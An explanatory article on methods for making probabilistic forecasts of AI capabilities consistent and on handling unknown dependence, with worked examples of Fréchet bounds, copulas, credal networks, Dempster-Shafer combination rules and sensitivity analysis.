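Language models usually forecast each question separately, so their answers can contradict each other. A model might give a probability of 0.30 that an AI system will finish a day-long project by some date and 0.40 that it will finish a week-long one. If the longer project is strictly harder, at least one number must be wrong. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 0.35. But if 0.30 was right for the day-long project, the adjustment makes that forecast less accurate.

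Yuan and colleagues use the reasons behind the forecasts to decide which one to change. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions whose probabilities must follow a rule:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- The probabilities of a complete set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, must also add up to 1.
- An event can't be more probable than another event that it implies.

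GPT-5.1 searches for news and forecasts every question in the group, about seven on average. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, then reads all the forecasts together with the reasons for them and revises the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy on the original questions, consistency within each group, and staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions about future events. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of the three rules fell by 82% to 90%. Comparisons with simpler methods help show where the improvement came from:

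| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs, with no revision | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that satisfies the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| Revision without the reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
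| GPT-5.1 asked to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Clearly, reading the reasons improved accuracy, since the method lost most of its gain without them. Consistency doesn't seem to have improved accuracy. Training without the reward for consistency gave almost the same Brier score, as did replacing the related questions with ten runs of the original one. The full method's Brier score also didn't differ statistically significantly from that of a plain average of ten runs (p = 0.21). The method more clearly succeeded in removing most of the contradictions without making the forecasts less accurate, which simpler ways of enforcing the rules did less well.

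Consistency checks also can't reveal an error that related forecasts share. If leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is, a forecaster may overestimate its chances of completing day-long, week-long and month-long projects. The checks will miss this if the forecaster still gives longer projects lower probabilities.

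## Bounds and ranges when the dependence is unknown

A forecaster may suspect that several links share a cause without knowing how strongly it connects them. Probability theory still sets a lowest and a highest possible answer. For claims with probabilities a₁ to aₙ, these *Fréchet bounds* are:

max(0, a₁ + ... + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest a

the largest a ≤ P(at least one holds) ≤ min(1, a₁ + ... + aₙ)

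If four links each have a probability of 0.8 and their dependence is unknown, the probability that all four hold is between 0.2 and 0.8. It is 0.2 if the failures never overlap, because each link fails in a different 20% of cases. It is 0.8 if the failures always coincide, because all four links then fail in the same 20% of cases. For two chains with a probability of 0.4 each, the probability that at least one works is between 0.4, if they always succeed together, and 0.8, if they never do.

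George Boole had at least the first of these bounds in 1854, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004). Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these bounds without some information about the dependence.

The bounds apply to *marginal* probabilities, meaning each link's probability on its own. If each 0.8 is already conditional on success at all earlier links, the chain rule gives a single value, 0.41, instead of a range.

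### Knowing only the direction

Forecasters can often at least rule out negative dependence. If success at some links never makes success at the next less likely, the product of the links' probabilities is the minimum probability that all of them hold, and noisy-OR gives the maximum probability that at least one holds.

| | Nothing known | Dependence not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Four links of 0.8 all hold | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.41 to 0.8 |
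| At least one of two chains of 0.4 works | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.64 |
| At least one of two chains works, each with four links of 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

The last row is still wide because the two errors have opposite effects. When every link depended on one trend, the correct answer for that row was 0.73.

Ferson and colleagues give engineering examples of positive and negative dependence. Parts with the same manufacturer and repair history tend to fail together. If one of two backup systems always starts first, it takes most of the wear, so the two are less likely to wear out together. In AI forecasts, competition for computing power and political reactions to fast progress can make dependence negative, so a forecaster should consider them before using the narrower range.

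Checking the links two at a time isn't enough. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three claims: the first coin is heads, the second is heads, and the coins differ. Each has probability 0.5 and every pair is independent, but all three can never be true together. Their joint probability is therefore 0, which is below the product of 0.125, so the product is not a minimum.

### Copulas and a curve over the correlation

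A *copula* is a function that combines marginal probabilities into a joint probability, so a forecaster can vary the dependence while leaving each link's own probability unchanged. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contrasts copulas, which need only a view about how strongly things go together, with Bayesian networks, which need a view about what causes what.

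For two true-or-false claims, a single number describes the dependence completely. If r is the correlation between them, with true coded as 1 and false as 0, then:

P(A and B) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

For two chains of 0.4, the probability that at least one works is therefore 0.64 − 0.24r.

The probabilities of two claims limit the values their correlation, r, can take. For claims with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, Ferson and colleagues show that r must lie between −0.34 and 0.83, and that setting it to −1 would give an impossible joint probability of −0.124. They also describe another measure, based on a family called Frank copulas, that allows any value from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.2 on this measure gives a joint probability of 0.070, compared with 0.101 using r, so forecasters need to say which measure they are using.

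With more than two links, the forecaster also has to choose a copula. A simple one assumes that a single random draw decides all the links with probability r, and that the links are otherwise independent. If four links each have a probability of 0.8, every pair then has correlation r, and the probability that all four hold is 0.41 + 0.39r.

| Correlation | Four links of 0.8 all hold | At least one of two chains of 0.4 works |
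|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A forecaster can plot a column against the correlation and publish the curve in place of one number. For the two chains, the forecaster could report a probability of 0.64 if the routes are independent, 0.40 if they succeed and fail together, and below 0.5 once the correlation passes 0.58. A reader who only needs to know whether the ability is more likely than not can focus on whether the correlation is above or below 0.58.

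The shape of the curve depends on the copula, and Touzet and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing one as a drawback. In the four-stage forecast with a shared trend, each pair of stages has a correlation of 0.42. The simple copula gives 0.57 at that correlation, but the correct answer is 0.61.

### Networks with ranges in their tables

Forecasters may also be unsure of the link probabilities. An interval-valued or *credal* network has the same arrows as a Bayesian network, but its probability tables contain ranges instead of single values. It gives the lowest and highest probabilities that values within those ranges can produce.

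In the newspaper chain, the forecaster might say only that each claim has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the previous one is true and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is false. Using the low values at every step gives 0.70, 0.55, 0.475 and 0.44. Using the high values gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.825 and 0.81. The probability that the model can finish the week-long project is therefore between 0.44 and 0.81, compared with 0.625 from the central values.

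Without the newspaper story (that is, if X0 is false), the range is 0.38 to 0.75. For any one set of values in the unknown tables, the story raises the probability by the product of the four gaps, which is between 0.3⁴ and 0.7⁴, or 0.01 and 0.24. Subtracting one range from the other would wrongly give a change of −0.31 to +0.44, because it ignores the fact that the same tables apply in both cases. Ferson and colleagues warn more generally that when an uncertain number appears twice in a calculation, treating the two appearances separately counts its uncertainty twice.

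As in any Bayesian network, a missing arrow can still put the correct answer outside the range.

### Belief, plausibility and CSET's triplets

*Dempster-Shafer theory*, also called evidence theory, lets an analyst leave part of the evidence uncommitted. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends it for questions about AI catastrophe, where ignorance matters more than randomness. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone who generalises from the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

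Lohn writes such assessments as triplets [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I, so the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Triplets can distinguish opinions that a single probability would merge. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), so an expert with a settled view, [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who knows almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], both get 0.25. Another common method instead splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which leaves the first expert at 0.25 but moves the second to 0.499.

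One of Lohn's examples combines two experts. Expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of no catastrophe, and expert B is 20% and 80% certain. An analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so the analyst multiplies their numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] for A and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] for B. *Dempster's rule* then multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other:

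| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: no catastrophe (0.24) | B: unknown (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.045)** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe |
| **A: unknown (0.7)** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, no catastrophe | 0.4900, unknown |

The "catastrophe" cells add up to 0.0762, the "no catastrophe" cells to 0.4077, and the conflict to 0.0261. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other masses by 1 − 0.0261, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead, which gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. Under both rules, the plausibility of catastrophe is just under 0.6.

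The rules differ much more when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert puts 0.99 on AI assistance as the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up and 0.01 on new data. Another puts 0.99 on a bigger training run and 0.01 on new data. Dempster's rule gives new data a belief of 1, because it is the only cause that both experts consider possible. Yager's rule more sensibly gives it 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

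Triplets can also speed up calculations in interval-valued networks, but they make the ranges wider. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) find in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* that belief functions give ranges about 40% wider than necessary in long chains of true-or-false claims, and about twice as wide as necessary when each claim has five possible states. In the newspaper chain, belief functions give 0.40 to 0.84 instead of 0.44 to 0.81. The exact range is easy to calculate for a single chain, so the shortcut would be useful mainly in more complicated graphs, where Sangalli and colleagues have not tested it.

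### A rule for sources that overlap

Combining the two experts' assessments reduced ignorance from 0.70 to 0.50. That makes sense if the experts had separate evidence, but not if they had read the same articles. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh (2013) says the only essential restriction on Dempster's rule in the usual versions of the theory is that the sources must be independent. Lohn also says both rules are for independent experts.

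The problem is clearest when neither expert has evidence against catastrophe. With triplets of [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is a noisy-OR. Ten experts who each had a belief of 0.2 would have a combined belief of 0.89, even if all ten had read the same paper.

Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, proposes a *cautious rule* that doesn't assume independence. For triplets, it works in three steps:

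1. Calculate a weight for each side of each expert's evidence: I / (C + I) for catastrophe and I / (N + I) for no catastrophe. A lower weight means stronger evidence.
2. For each side, keep the lowest weight among the experts. Dempster's rule would multiply the weights instead.
3. Turn the remaining weights back into a triplet. A weight of w becomes a belief of 1 − w in that side and ignorance of w, and Dempster's rule combines the two sides.

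In the simple case, the weights for catastrophe are 0.85 and 0.8. The cautious rule keeps the smaller weight, 0.8, so the belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, however many experts repeat the same evidence. This equals the Fréchet minimum for "at least one holds". For Lohn's two partly reliable experts, the weights are 0.940 and 0.921 for catastrophe, and 0.733 and 0.745 for no catastrophe. Keeping 0.921 and 0.733 gives a belief of 0.059 in catastrophe and 0.251 in no catastrophe, with 0.690 uncommitted.

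| Rule | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 | Independent sources |
| Yager | 0.076 | 0.408 | 0.516 | Independent sources that conflict |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.248 | 0.700 | Different readings of the same evidence |
| Cautious | 0.059 | 0.251 | 0.690 | Reliable sources with unknown overlap |

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, for experts who have reviewed the same material. Like the cautious rule, it returns the same report when given two identical ones. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) requires this property of any rule that combines dependent sources, and mentions plain averaging as the simplest rule that has it.

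The cautious rule discards information when the experts are independent, since it keeps only the stronger evidence on each side. It also requires every expert to admit some ignorance, which Denœux considers reasonable because hardly any evidence is conclusive. Finally, it assumes that the sources are reliable. For overlapping sources of which perhaps only one is reliable, *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) lists the bold rule instead.

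### Whether a range is useful

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or only about how much is unknown. In one of Lohn's examples, two groups put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25, but both have the same belief in it, 0.0005. They differ in how much evidence they see against it and how much they consider unknown.

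A wide range may not help anyone decide if it includes the probability at which the best choice changes. Suppose a company can spend $3 million to prepare for a capability that would otherwise cost it $10 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the capability has a probability above 0.3. If the capability needs four links, each with a probability of 0.8, and nothing is known about their dependence, the range is 0.2 to 0.8, which doesn't settle the choice. Ruling out negative dependence raises the minimum to 0.41, so the company should prepare.

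Ranges are also harder to score. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed scoring rule is strictly proper for ranges if forecasters don't know how the decision-maker will use their forecasts. Scoring the midpoint, for example, would give "between 0.2 and 0.8" the same score as "0.5".

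Singh and colleagues offer a way around this, though it is much more complicated than a Brier score. The decision-maker tells forecasters the possible methods for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst, and how likely each is to apply. A random draw then picks the method used for scoring. Forecasters who knew the method in advance could tailor their answers to it, but the random draw makes an honest range the best report.

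Lohn concedes that triplets could be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and that the various combination rules can give strange and conflicting results. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, which a forecaster can pursue by publishing a range or curve while still recording a single probability for scoring. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar practice in which risk analysts draw several risk curves on one chart, so that the distance between them shows how much the experts or data sources disagree.

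### Checking a chain against a direct forecast

A direct forecast estimates the last claim without going through the links, for example from how quickly earlier models gained similar abilities. Comparing it with the chain can expose a bad link:

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the chain's result for a direct forecast of the same claim by the same date.
2. Calculate the chain with its false branches, using a plausible range for each link and for any dependence between them.
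3. If the direct forecast lies inside the resulting range, treat the two as compatible. They may rely on the same evidence, so this isn't independent confirmation.
4. If it lies outside, change one input at a time and see which could close the gap at a believable value. Then change any inputs that share an assumption together.
5. Investigate the input that has a large effect, is really in doubt, and is practical to test.

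Step 4 is a *sensitivity analysis*, a study of how changes in a model's inputs affect its results. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) extends sensitivity analysis to models that use ranges and belief functions.

Suppose the direct forecast for the week-long project is 0.35. The newspaper chain gave 0.625, with a range of 0.44 to 0.81, so the forecaster has to explain the disagreement. The table shows how the 0.625 changes when the forecaster lowers the probability of one claim in the chain given that the previous claim is true.

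| Link lowered | From 0.8 to 0.6 | From 0.8 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story to real score | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| Real score to new problems | 0.585 | 0.465 |
| New problems to large codebase | 0.555 | 0.345 |
| Large codebase to week-long project | 0.495 | 0.105 |

Checking the newspaper's accuracy would not help here, because the chain would stay at 0.525 even if the story were certainly wrong about the score. The third link could explain the gap only if its probability were almost zero. The last link could explain it if its probability were 0.38, or 0.5 if the forecaster also lowered its false branch from 0.3 to 0.1.

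So the forecaster should find out what share of the models that already work well in large codebases can finish week-long projects. If about 40% can, the chain's estimate falls to 0.37 and the disagreement almost disappears. If about 80% can, the estimate stays at 0.625, and the direct forecaster has to support 0.35 with other evidence or raise that estimate.
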